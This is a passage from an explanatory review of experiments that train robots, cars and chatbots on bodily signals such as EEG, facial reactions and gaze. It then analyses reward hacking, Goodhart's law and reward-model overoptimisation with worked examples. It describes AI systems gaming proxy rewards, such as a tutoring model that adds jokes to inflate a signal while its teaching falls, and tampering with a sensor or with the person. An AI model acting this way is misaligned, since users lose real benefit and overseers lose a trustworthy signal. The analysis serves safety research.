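Ravishankar and colleagues also show how far accuracy can fall without such shortcuts. One study reported 94% accuracy in distinguishing ten characters, but participants had written each character in a different place on a tablet. Using only one component of the EEG, which reflected sideways eye movements, still gave 85.6% accuracy. A study that seems to have avoided these problems reached about 26.2% on ten letters, compared with 10% for guessing. The two studies differed in other ways, so the shortcuts may not explain the whole gap.

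In their own experiment, Ravishankar and colleagues mixed four letters in a nearly random order and tested their decoders on separate stretches of the recording. The best decoder averaged 41.3% accuracy when given the exact start time of each movement, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 32.4% when the decoder was given only the time of the signal to write. Emotion is similarly hard to decode outside the laboratory, because irritation with an assistant has no marked starting point.

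Ravishankar and colleagues argue that researchers have to remove shortcuts from the experiment itself, because classifiers will almost always find traces that remain after the data is cleaned. Different ways of choosing the test data remove different shortcuts.

| Test data | What the decoder can still exploit |
|---|---|
| Random windows from the same recordings | The clip, the time and the person |
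| New clips, same people | The person, and the time if emotions came in blocks |
| New people, same clips | The clip, and the time if everyone saw the clips in the same order |
| New people and new clips, in random order | Differences between types of clip, such as faster editing in happy ones |

Testing on new people is not enough if they watch the same clips as everyone else. Clip order can cause the same problem with heart and skin signals. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* used clips for five emotions in a fixed order, and acknowledges that the order or participants' fatigue may have influenced its findings.

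Even the last test in the table measures performance within one experiment. Yin and colleagues note that researchers often build EEG emotion models that work for different people in the same dataset, but these models are still difficult to transfer between datasets because the equipment, procedures and clips differ. An assistant in someone's home would face a new person, new equipment and events that no researcher had chosen.

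*Implicit measurement of emotional experience and its dynamics* used EEG to distinguish responses to happy, sad, frightening and disgusting clips. The paper states that it did not necessarily measure those emotions, but used their names for the experiences the clips produced. Better testing cannot fix this limitation of the labels. A decoder trained this way might correctly detect that someone is watching a sad film. If a recommendation system treated sadness as disapproval, it would lose reward for suggesting a tragedy that the viewer had asked for and was glad to have seen.

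## Experiments that train or score systems with bodily signals

Researchers have used bodily signals to teach robots, improve simulated drivers and predict which chatbot answer a person will prefer. To judge what each experiment shows about approval, it helps to know what label the researchers trained the decoder to predict, whether a person watched the system as it learned, and whether the researchers measured approval separately so that they could compare it with the signal.

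Evidence that a bodily signal reflects approval has to come from cases where the person's judgement could differ from the researchers' definition of success, because a system can learn its task well whether or not the signal reflects approval.

### People watching a system learn

*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) taught a robot arm to obey hand gestures using only error-related potentials (ErrPs) as the reward. A person gestured for the arm to move left, right or forward while a sensor tracked their hand. The learning algorithm chose one of the three movements, and the person watched the arm carry it out. A decoder then checked two overlapping stretches of the person's EEG for an error response. The algorithm received 1 if the decoder found no error response in either stretch and 0 otherwise. Both stretches had to be clear in order to make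 the 1s more trustworthy.

The team had trained the decoder beforehand, while participants watched preprogrammed movements. The label was whether each movement matched the instruction, and 11% did not. Seven people then taught a simulated arm and seven taught a real one, with two people doing both. The decoder's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 91% with the simulated arm and 90% with the real one. The simulated arm chose the right movement 89% of the time, and the real arm 92%.

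The real arm made only 34 errors across all seven participants, so a sensitivity of 100% could mean that the decoder detected four errors out of four. For two participants it detected only about half of the errors, yet the arm's choices were still correct 90% and 88% of the time. The algorithm also had a head start, because the team first trained it on another person's gestures with simulated perfect feedback. When one participant tried the system without this training, learning was still stable.

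In this experiment, a correct action and an approved one were almost the same. Someone who gestures left presumably wants the arm to go left, and participants chose their own commands for the real arm. The team used video to check whether each movement matched the gesture and did not ask participants what they thought of it. With commands this simple, asking would probably have added little. The experiment did not test how people would respond to an arm that disobeyed for a good reason, such as to avoid hitting someone's hand.

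Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used facial and head movements instead. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. To make them care about the outcome, the researchers paid them more when the taxi earned more. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, so they had no reason to exaggerate their expressions the way some trainers of the Super Mario agent had.

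The decoder learned to use the participant's movements around the time of an event to predict which of the three events had occurred. It did not have to identify an emotion, so it avoided the inference that Barrett criticises. If participants tended to smile at crashes, for example, the decoder could learn to treat a smile as a sign of a crash.

The six researchers watched the recordings with the objects in the game disguised and tried to rank the three events by value, to find out how much information the faces contained. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. Their mean score was 0.21, and only the best of them, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than chance. The decoder also beat chance on recordings of the same participants that the team had set aside.

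Ten new people then watched a taxi that used their reactions to update its estimate of what each event was worth. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi acting at random, which is a weak baseline. In seven, the ranking with the highest estimated probability at the end was one that leads to the best possible behaviour. The team also used the decoder, which had been trained only on the taxi, to score a robot that sorted cans for recycling. Averaged across participants, the scores ranked eight recorded movements with a τ of 0.70.

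Cui and colleagues used money to give participants the same goal as the taxi, then treated the taxi's reward as a record of what participants wanted instead of measuring approval separately. This is a sensible way to obtain labels, but it cannot show what the decoder would do if participants' goals differed from the taxi's. An experiment could test this by paying some participants for crashes. If the decoder tracks what people want, these participants' reactions to crashes should resemble other participants' reactions to pickups.

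### A simulated arm with an EEG reward

The simulated arm that Kim and colleagues trained on replayed EEG had the harder task of moving a can to a target without hitting other objects. The team compared three rewards. A "sparse" reward gave points only for completing the task and deducted points for collisions. A "dense" reward also gave points for staying close to an ideal path the team had defined. The EEG version added *r* = 1 − *p* to the sparse reward, where *p* is the estimated probability of an ErrP.

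Each arm trained for 150,000 steps. The table shows the results for the last third of training.

| Reward | Success rate | Deviation from the ideal path |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.52 ± 0.17 |
| Sparse plus EEG | 0.39 ± 0.39 | 0.45 ± 0.10 |
| Dense | 0.54 ± 0.45 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |

The EEG reward greatly improved the performance of an arm that never succeeded without it, though the results varied widely. It also helped when the decoder was mediocre. The team trained each participant's decoder on data from the other eleven people, and it was typically 70% to 90% accurate.

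The paper describes the resulting movements as closer to what users prefer, but it measured their closeness to the predefined path. None of the twelve people who provided the EEG had stated a preference about that path. The arm trained with EEG also took less direct routes than the arm trained with the dense reward (path efficiency of 0.59 versus 0.74). The paper attributes this to following people's implicit preferences instead of the shortest route. But the arm trained with the sparse reward had an efficiency of 0.60 without any EEG, so an indirect route is not evidence of a preference.

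Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same EEG dataset in a follow-up with a different formula:

total reward = sparse reward + α(0.5 − *p*)

Here α is the weight on the EEG signal. When the decoder is completely unsure, *p* is 0.5 and the signal adds nothing. When *p* is 0.8, the signal subtracts 0.3α, whereas the earlier formula still gave the arm a small positive reward.

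When every episode has the same number of steps, subtracting 0.5 from each step's reward does not change which policy earns the most. It can change the best policy if the episode ends as soon as the arm succeeds. With 1 − *p*, every additional step adds some reward, so the arm could earn more by delaying success. The newer formula reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because an additional step still adds reward whenever *p* is below 0.5.

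The follow-up trained arms for 250,000 steps with different values of α.

| Weight α | Success rate | Path efficiency | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no EEG) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 0.65 ± 0.24 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 0.77 ± 0.25 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
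| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

Success was highest at an EEG weight of 0.3. At 0.5, success was lower than with no EEG, although collisions were fewest. The paper suggests that a heavy weight amplified the noise in the signal and made the arm too cautious, though the arm may also have been raising the signal at the expense of the task.

The spreads are so wide that either pattern could be due to chance. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, the difference between success rates of 0.37 and 0.22 would need about 60 independent runs in each condition to be twice its standard error, and the difference in collisions between weights of 0 and 0.5 would need nearly 2,800. The paper does not give the number of runs for each row. It also states that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but compared with the average without EEG, the average was higher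 at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and only slightly lower at 0.3.

The original study compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and obtained the best results at 0.7. The two studies used different formulas and training lengths, so their weights may not be comparable. Their starting points also differed, and an arm that never succeeds on its own has more to gain from an additional signal than one that already succeeds 22% of the time.

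### Matching old recordings to new movements

Replayed EEG can teach the arm about its movements only if the choice of recording depends on what the arm has just done. The original study describes feeding "time-aligned epochs" to the decoder, and the follow-up describes streaming the recordings in sequence. Neither gives a rule for which recording should follow which movement. Kim's (2025) master's thesis on the original study, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, repeats that study's description without adding a rule.

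The meaning of the results depends heavily on the missing rule. Suppose the software replayed an error recording whenever the arm came close to an obstacle and an ordinary recording the rest of the time. If the decoder's estimate averaged 0.7 for error recordings and 0.3 for ordinary ones, the arm would earn an average of 0.3 near obstacles and 0.7 elsewhere. It would learn to keep its distance, but only because a programmer had decided that coming close was an error, and the EEG would just add noise to that rule.

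If the software instead replayed the recordings in their original order, whatever the arm did, every movement would earn the same reward on average. The signal would contain no information about which movements were better. Any improvement would have to come from something else, such as a change in how the arm explored or chance differences between runs.

The team must also have used some of the EEG data for more than one step. Each recording lasted two seconds, so a separate one for each of the 150,000 steps would have required more than 83 hours of EEG for a single training run. The software could have reused recordings, taken overlapping segments or applied one recording to many steps.

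Two controls would help show what the EEG contributed. The first would shuffle the recordings so that they had no connection with the arm's movements. If the arm still learned as well, the people's responses could not be the reason. The second would replace the EEG with a programmed error rule that made mistakes as often as the decoder did. If the arm learned equally well, the EEG would have provided nothing that the rule could not. Neither study reports either kind of control.

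Even with a good matching rule, the people in the recordings could not get bored, raise their standards or object to a new kind of movement. The two studies therefore test whether an algorithm can learn from a reward about as noisy as an EEG decoder's output. This is useful to know before asking participants to wear an EEG cap for days.

### Labels that leave out the viewer's opinion

Most of these experiments label their training data using task performance as a substitute for approval. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, did this with fNIRS recordings of blood oxygen. They recruited 25 people to watch or control a robot arm, a simulated lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. In the watching condition, the agent played well at first, then switched at an unpredictable moment to playing badly for the rest of the episode. The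 researchers labelled everything after the switch as suboptimal.

They also made a finer measure of performance by comparing each action with the choices of ten near-optimal policies. This avoids penalising an agent merely for taking a different good route. But a viewer might still disagree with the label. For example, a nervous viewer might want a cautious landing that all ten policies would avoid.

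The decoders' average F1 score was 67% for distinguishing good play from bad and 46% for distinguishing three levels of performance. Both averages are for people whose data had been used to train the decoders. The table shows the two-level scores for the watching tasks, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Task | Familiar people | New people | New people after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
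| Lunar lander | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Flappy Bird | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Calibration used about a fifth of the new person's data and brought only a modest improvement.

The scores for familiar people may be too high because of data leakage, as in some emotion studies. The windows cut from the recordings generally lasted 5 to 7 seconds and began 1 or 2 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared much of their data. Bad play always followed good play within an episode, so a slow drift in blood oxygen could also have helped the decoder. The scores for new people could be near chance because the decoder relied on these shortcuts, because people's brains differ, or both.

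Santaniello and colleagues did not train an agent with the signal, so they could not observe whether one would learn from it. Participants completed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, but it has no question about whether the agent did well. Some described watching the lander and the bird as "boring". A bored viewer may notice that an agent has crashed without minding, and the label would be the same whether or not they minded.

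Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, moved further from the viewer's opinion by using the size of a brain response as the label. Twenty people in a virtual-reality driving simulator followed a car that braked without warning. The researchers measured the P3, a positive wave that peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after an event and is often larger when the event is rare or unexpected. They set a threshold that split the trials evenly into strong and weak responses.

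They then trained a neural network to predict from images of the road whether a driver's response would be strong, and it was 82% accurate. This resembles Donoso's suggestion that a second model could predict a brain signal when no one is wearing a sensor. A simulated self-driving car learned with nobody watching and received the prediction as a penalty. It also received penalties of 100 for a collision and 1 for being almost stationary, and a reward for keeping a suitable distance.

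The brain-based penalty seems to have helped. The table gives driving scores out of 100, which combine the distance completed with deductions for collisions.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| With a reward model trained on people's preferences | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| With predicted brain responses | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

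Emergency braking improved greatly over standard training. The evidence that brain responses work better than preferences is weak, because it comes from only five cars trained with each method. If the spreads are standard deviations across the five cars, the 13-point difference in emergency braking is smaller than its standard error of about 22 points.

The preference data came from three people who compared 2,000 pairs of two-second clips in about ten hours. Zhuang and colleagues present EEG as a way to avoid this time-consuming work. But they had to recruit 32 drivers to get usable data from 20, because the other 12 had motion sickness or were not engaged enough in the driving.

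The P3 also probably did not reflect participants' opinions of the driving. The wave was much smaller when software controlled the speed and participants only had to steer, so it seems to have depended on having to react. Someone riding in a self-driving car doesn't have to react when the car ahead brakes, so they might show a weak P3 even if they disliked how their own car responded.

The penalty also depends on the scene, not on how the car responds, so a smooth stop that impresses the passenger could still bring the full penalty. The network may therefore be detecting hazards, which would explain why it reduces collisions. To test whether the brain data added anything, the researchers could train another network to predict ordinary signs of danger, such as the time left before a collision, and use its output as the penalty instead.

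### Labels that people gave themselves

Researchers can also train a decoder on what people say they prefer, as Zhang and colleagues did for their image generator. Ten people each viewed 130 generated images with their prompts and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best decoder identified their answers with 80.7% accuracy, using EEG from between 2.3 and 0.3 seconds before the button press.

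The decoder was most accurate one to two seconds before the press and became less accurate as the press approached, which suggests that it was not relying mainly on preparation for the movement. It could still have used other clues, such as people's eye movements when they noticed a flaw in the image.

The researchers asked for a second rating immediately after the first and discarded trials in which the two disagreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes cases where people were ambivalent. In ordinary use, the system would have to decide whether to revise those images too, so 80.7% may overstate how well it would perform.

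When the decoder estimates that satisfaction is less likely than not, another model rewrites the prompt and the generator tries again. The person sees the images change, but the generator isn't updated and would make the same mistake the next day. The paper reports that people were more satisfied on average than in the baseline settings. Satisfaction is a more direct test of approval than a task score, though people formed these judgments within seconds. All ten participants were healthy young adults, whereas the system is meant for people with impaired speech or movement.

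Decoding a preference is useful for training only if the signal adds to what developers can already predict. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) addresses this for models that answer questions about images, using EEG recorded from 21 people as they compared pairs of answers. The EEG contained information about which answer they preferred and was more closely related to human preferences than to AI-generated labels.

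The team then combined the EEG with existing reward models. Real EEG consistently gave better results than random noise, so the signal contained some relevant information. The simulated arm studies lack this kind of control. However, the combination did not outperform the reward models alone, so recording EEG would not have helped a developer who already had one of those models.

Gaze and mouse movements produced a clearer gain. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded 59 online workers as they questioned chatbots about topics of their choice. Webcam software estimated where each worker was looking, and a website tracked the mouse. When workers compared answers side by side, reward models that used only the text predicted their stated preferences with about 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A model that also used reading and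 mouse behaviour reached 64%. Workers tended to spend longer on an answer they liked and to read more of it.

The mouse data was more informative than the gaze data. Accuracy was 62.7% without the gaze data and 60.9% without the mouse data. One reason is that people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer. Some of the measurements also covered the time when workers were marking their preference, so the mouse data may have partly reflected the act of answering as well as how they read.

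The team used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models and had GPT-4.1 mini score the results out of 10. Preferences predicted from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, while those from the version without gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze made the predictions more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19, which the team attributes to noise in the gaze data. A decoder that predicts people's stated preferences more accurately therefore does not always provide better training data.

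Training directly on the workers' stated preferences gave a gain of only 0.11. The team used a different method for the preferences predicted from behaviour, which gave more weight to confident predictions. The stated preferences came without a measure of confidence, so the smaller gain does not show that behaviour was a better guide.

Chang and colleagues also ran a small human evaluation, which comes closer than any other test here to a separate measure of informed approval. For 30 prompts, workers who were told to check facts online compared one language model's answers before and after training on preferences predicted from gaze, mouse and text. They gave the trained version the higher overall score 36.7% of the time and the untrained version 15.0% of the time, with the rest tied. When the training preferences were predicted from text alone, the untrained version came out slightly ahead.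 The fact-checked comparison is useful because the workers who supplied the original preferences knew little about their topics. However, it tested only one model and did not record anyone's gaze or mouse movements as they judged the trained answers.

### Usefulness and approval

The table gives the answers to the three questions for each experiment.

| Experiment | What the decoder learned to predict | Did a person watch the system learn? | Was approval measured separately? |
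|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, gestures | Whether a movement matched the instruction | Yes | No |
| Cui and colleagues, taxi | Which event had occurred | Yes, in ten sessions | No |
| Kim and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, simulated arm | Whether another robot had made an error | No | No |
| Santaniello and colleagues, fNIRS | How well the agent was playing | No agent was trained | No |
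| Zhuang and colleagues, driving | The strength of a driver's brain response | No | No, only to train a rival reward model |
| Zhang and colleagues, images | The person's own rating | They saw images revised, but the generator did not learn | Yes, as reported satisfaction |
| *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, answers about images | Preferences between two answers | No | Only as the label |
| Chang and colleagues, chatbots | The person's own preference | No | Yes, by other people in a small check |

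These experiments give good reason to think bodily signals can be useful. Live ErrPs were accurate enough to teach a robot three commands, and facial reactions helped identify which events were valuable in the taxi experiment. The driving study suggests that even a network's prediction of a brain response can help. The signals seem most useful when there is otherwise very little feedback. They are less useful compared with a good reward model, as the EEG comparison with existing models showed.

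The evidence that bodily signals can stand in for approval is much weaker. In the experiments where a system learned while participants were present, the researchers had arranged for them to want what the task rewarded. Where participants supplied their own preferences, the system either did not learn or learned after they had left. No experiment trained a system on a live signal and then asked the same people for a considered judgement of what it had learned.

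A simple robot would be enough for such an experiment. People could watch an arm tidy a desk while it learned from their ErrPs, and some could have a reason to want a particular object left where it was. The researchers would ask them to judge the arm's movements at the start and again after training. If the reward had risen but people's judgement of the arm had not, the signal would have stopped tracking approval during training. Researchers could not detect this from the signal's accuracy before training.

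## Why training against a proxy widens its errors

A signal can stop tracking approval during training because training reinforces any action that scores well, even for reasons unrelated to approval.

### Reward hacking and similar problems

Reward hacking is raising the measured reward in ways that either harm or fail to serve what the reward was meant to represent. Other problems can look similar.

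| Problem | Measured reward | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls, stays level or rises less than it could have |
| Random noise in the reward | Varies between recordings of the same action | Rises slowly, because the policy learns slowly |
| A poorly trained policy | Stays low | Stays low |
| Tampering with the reward channel | Rises because the system has altered the sensor, software or record | No longer affects the reward |

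*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking and notes that the boundary is imprecise. The boundary is even less clear with a bodily signal, because the person is part of the measuring instrument. A robot that knocks an electrode loose has tampered with the sensor, but it is debatable whether a robot that makes the person drowsy has done the same.

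Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies opposite to the true reward. Suppose an owner cares equally about a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen. A robot rewarded only for the attic would rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. A reward for both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never strictly reverses the owner's ranking. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Almost any bodily signal would therefore count as hackable, meaning that harm is possible but not necessarily likely.

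*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and training on the proxy must leave the true reward lower than under that policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short journeys when cars drove normally. Cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

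### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. If a designer keeps the robot movement with the best EEG score out of a hundred, that movement is probably good, but noise probably also inflated its score. Suppose approval and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. A movement that scores two points above average then has an expected approval only one point above average. The top-scoring movement is still the best choice available. *Goodhart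 Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's earlier essay, describes this variant as the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches extreme scores at which the usual relationship between the proxy and its target no longer holds. Passengers with lower skin conductance might be more comfortable with a car's driving within the ordinary range, but those with the lowest readings might be asleep. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate.

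*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Clear explanations may reduce workload and earn approval, but an assistant can also reduce workload by leaving out the difficult part of an explanation, which doesn't make it clearer. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, this problem disappears when someone only selects among existing cases. A workload score might therefore be safe for choosing between two finished explanations but unsafe as a reward for writing new ones.

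In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone else with different aims exploits the proxy. If a video site recommends whatever raises viewers' skin conductance, video makers have a reason to add sudden loud noises. The trained policy could also be the adversary if it became able to manipulate the signal deliberately.

### A signal that correlates at 0.99

A small constructed model shows how a nearly perfect signal can mislead. Suppose a camera scores a student's reactions to a tutoring assistant, and the score is

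*S* = *a* + 0.3*x*

Here *a* is what earns approval, such as useful teaching, and *x* is a nuisance cause, such as joking. Both are measured relative to their averages before training. At that stage they are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, so the correlation between the signal and approval is

1 / √(1² + 0.3² × 0.5²) = 1 / √1.0225 ≈ 0.99

Few measures in psychology do as well. Now let the assistant choose *a* and *x* within a limited budget, which represents the time and space it has for an answer:

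*a*² + *x*²/10 = 1

Dividing by 10 makes joking cheap compared with teaching. At the highest possible score, a little more of the budget must raise *S* by the same amount whether the assistant spends it on *a* or on *x*. Raising *a* adds 1 to the score per unit and uses up the budget at a rate of 2*a*. Raising *x* adds 0.3 per unit and uses up the budget at a rate of *x*/5. Therefore

1 / (2*a*) = 0.3 / (*x*/5), which gives *x* = 3*a*

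Substituting this into the budget gives 1.9*a*² = 1, so *a* ≈ 0.73, *x* ≈ 2.2 and *S* ≈ 1.38. An assistant that pursued approval alone would choose *a* = 1 and *x* = 0, for a score of 1. Maximising the signal instead raises the score by 38% but reduces what earns approval by 27%.

Joking is now more than four standard deviations above its average before training, so the researchers who validated the signal almost certainly never saw this much of it. The table shows that how far joking rises depends on the penalty for it.

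| Cost of *x* in the budget | Correlation before training | *a* after training | *x* after training | *S* after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*² | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| *x*²/10 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 1.38 |
| *x*²/100 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 9.5 | 3.16 |

A validation correlation depends partly on how much the nuisance cause happened to vary during the test. It does not measure how easily a system can change that cause afterwards. To measure that, researchers would have to change the nuisance cause deliberately or let a system try to raise the score.

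Economists reached a similar conclusion about bonuses. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) analyses a worker who can put effort into two activities, one or both of which affect the employer's performance measure. A measure is valuable if it leads the worker to do valuable things, even if its correlation with the worker's real contribution is low. Conversely, a division's earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together with the business cycle, but a bonus based on earnings can still lead managers to neglect the long term.

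Gibbons measures this alignment by the angle between the direction in which effort most increases the real contribution and the direction in which it most increases the measure. When *a* and *x* are rescaled so that equal amounts take equal effort, the angle in the tutoring example is about 43 degrees. Its cosine, 0.73, equals the value of *a* that the assistant ends up with.

Approval can rise before it falls. Suppose the assistant begins at *a* = 0 and *x* = 0, can leave some of its budget unused, and always changes in the direction that raises *S* fastest. At first both teaching and joking increase, and *a* reaches about 0.996 when the budget runs out. After that, it can raise *S* only by replacing teaching with jokes, and *a* falls to 0.73. A designer who stopped at the right moment would have an excellent assistant, but could not tell from the score alone when to stop.

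Whether this counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition depends on where the assistant started. An assistant that began at *a* = 0 has still improved. One that began at *a* = 0.9 has become worse, so it meets the definition if the signal correlated with approval in its original behaviour. In both cases, the assistant gained 0.65 points from jokes that earned no approval.

The budget resembles one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their example, a website's designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Sharing the budget equally gives each quantity 5, for a total of 20. Putting it all into the two rewarded quantities gives each about 7.1, for a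 total of 14.1. As the system optimises its reward, the total rises at first and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising a reward that leaves out anything people care about can eventually make them worse off by any amount.

### Overoptimisation of learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in GPT-3 language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

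The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. When the team kept the best of many answers, the gold score followed the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the distance from the starting policy, α sets the initial gain, and β sets the damage from going further. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, which suggests a better decoder would also delay the decline. The experiment omits any mismatch between the gold model and real people, so it may understate the problem.

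Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might be better within the training data, and a proxy that learned this would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. Random noise alone cannot explain the fall, since they show that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score.

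The size of rare errors also matters. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a reward made up of true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can behave almost exactly like the one it started from but very occasionally produce an output with an enormous error. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high, although it is no more useful than the original policy. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, stronger optimisation does improve the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

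Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. They suggest that models like those in the 2022 experiment became worse because the errors depended on the true value. Some bodily scores may have heavier tails. The theta/alpha ratio used to measure workload can become very large when alpha power is close to zero, and a single blink can produce a much larger signal than cortical activity does. Limiting the score to a fixed range prevents the catastrophe that Kwa and colleagues describe. The EEG reward *r* = 1 − *p* already has such a limit, because a probability lies between 0 and 1, but a policy can still get the full reward for the wrong reason.

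Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) extend these ideas to current language models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describing three interacting processes. Compression reduces many human values to a simple score, so good and bad behaviour can earn the same reward. Amplification occurs when training pushes the policy toward such cases. In co-adaptation, the policy and its evaluator change in response to each other and may settle on shared blind spots. With a bodily signal, the person adapts as well. Participants in Fuji and Natsume's maze experiment may have done so as the robot's disobedience became familiar.

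*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that compression into a single number does not make hacking inevitable, because one number can be enough to rank the options in a particular task. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited evaluation will under-invest in whatever the evaluation omits. The paper attributes the widening gap to the proxy, whatever the agent intends.

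### Does noise average out?

Errors that are independent of what the system does, such as random false alarms from an ErrP decoder, average out, although training then needs more data. If each reading of the tutoring score also contained random noise with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 10,000 readings would reduce that standard deviation to 0.01.

Averaging does not remove the 0.65 points that come from joking, because the jokes raise every reading. Such an error is systematic, meaning it changes predictably with the system's behaviour. Research on workload, ErrPs and emotion has found many possible causes. A display with less on it can reduce eye movements, a familiar movement can prevent surprise, and a joke can produce a smile. With more data, a policy finds these effects more reliably.

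An error can also average zero and still mislead. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right except when true value is between −1 and 1, where it has a random error with standard deviation 2. The average error is zero at every level of true value. But an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from an excellent output with none, so selecting for higher and higher scores brings the expected true value back to 0.

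Repeated measurements average out errors that differ each time, but not errors tied to a particular output. A learned model, such as the one that predicted brain responses in Zhuang and colleagues' driving experiment, can turn random noise in the original recordings into a fixed mistake about a particular kind of scene. The policy then receives the same wrong reward every time it produces that scene, and further training will not average out the mistake.

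### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

Developers often limit reward hacking by penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point, as the last term of Donoso's formula does. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average of log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of an output under the new and old policies. With no other limits, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's original probability by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

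*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) applies this rule to an example with two common outputs, each with a probability of 49%, and a bad one with a probability of 2%. The reward correlates with true acceptability in the original mixture, but the bad output has the highest reward. If its reward is 0.3 higher than that of either other output, its probability rises to about 5% with β = 0.3 and to 89% with β = 0.05.

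The same penalty can work well in the tutoring example. Suppose that *a* and *x* are normally distributed and that training changes their averages but not their spread. The budget now applies to the averages, and the KL divergence is *a*²/2 + 2*x*².

| Penalty weight β | Average *a* | Average *x* | Average *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 1.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.8 | 1.37 |
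| 0 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 1.38 |

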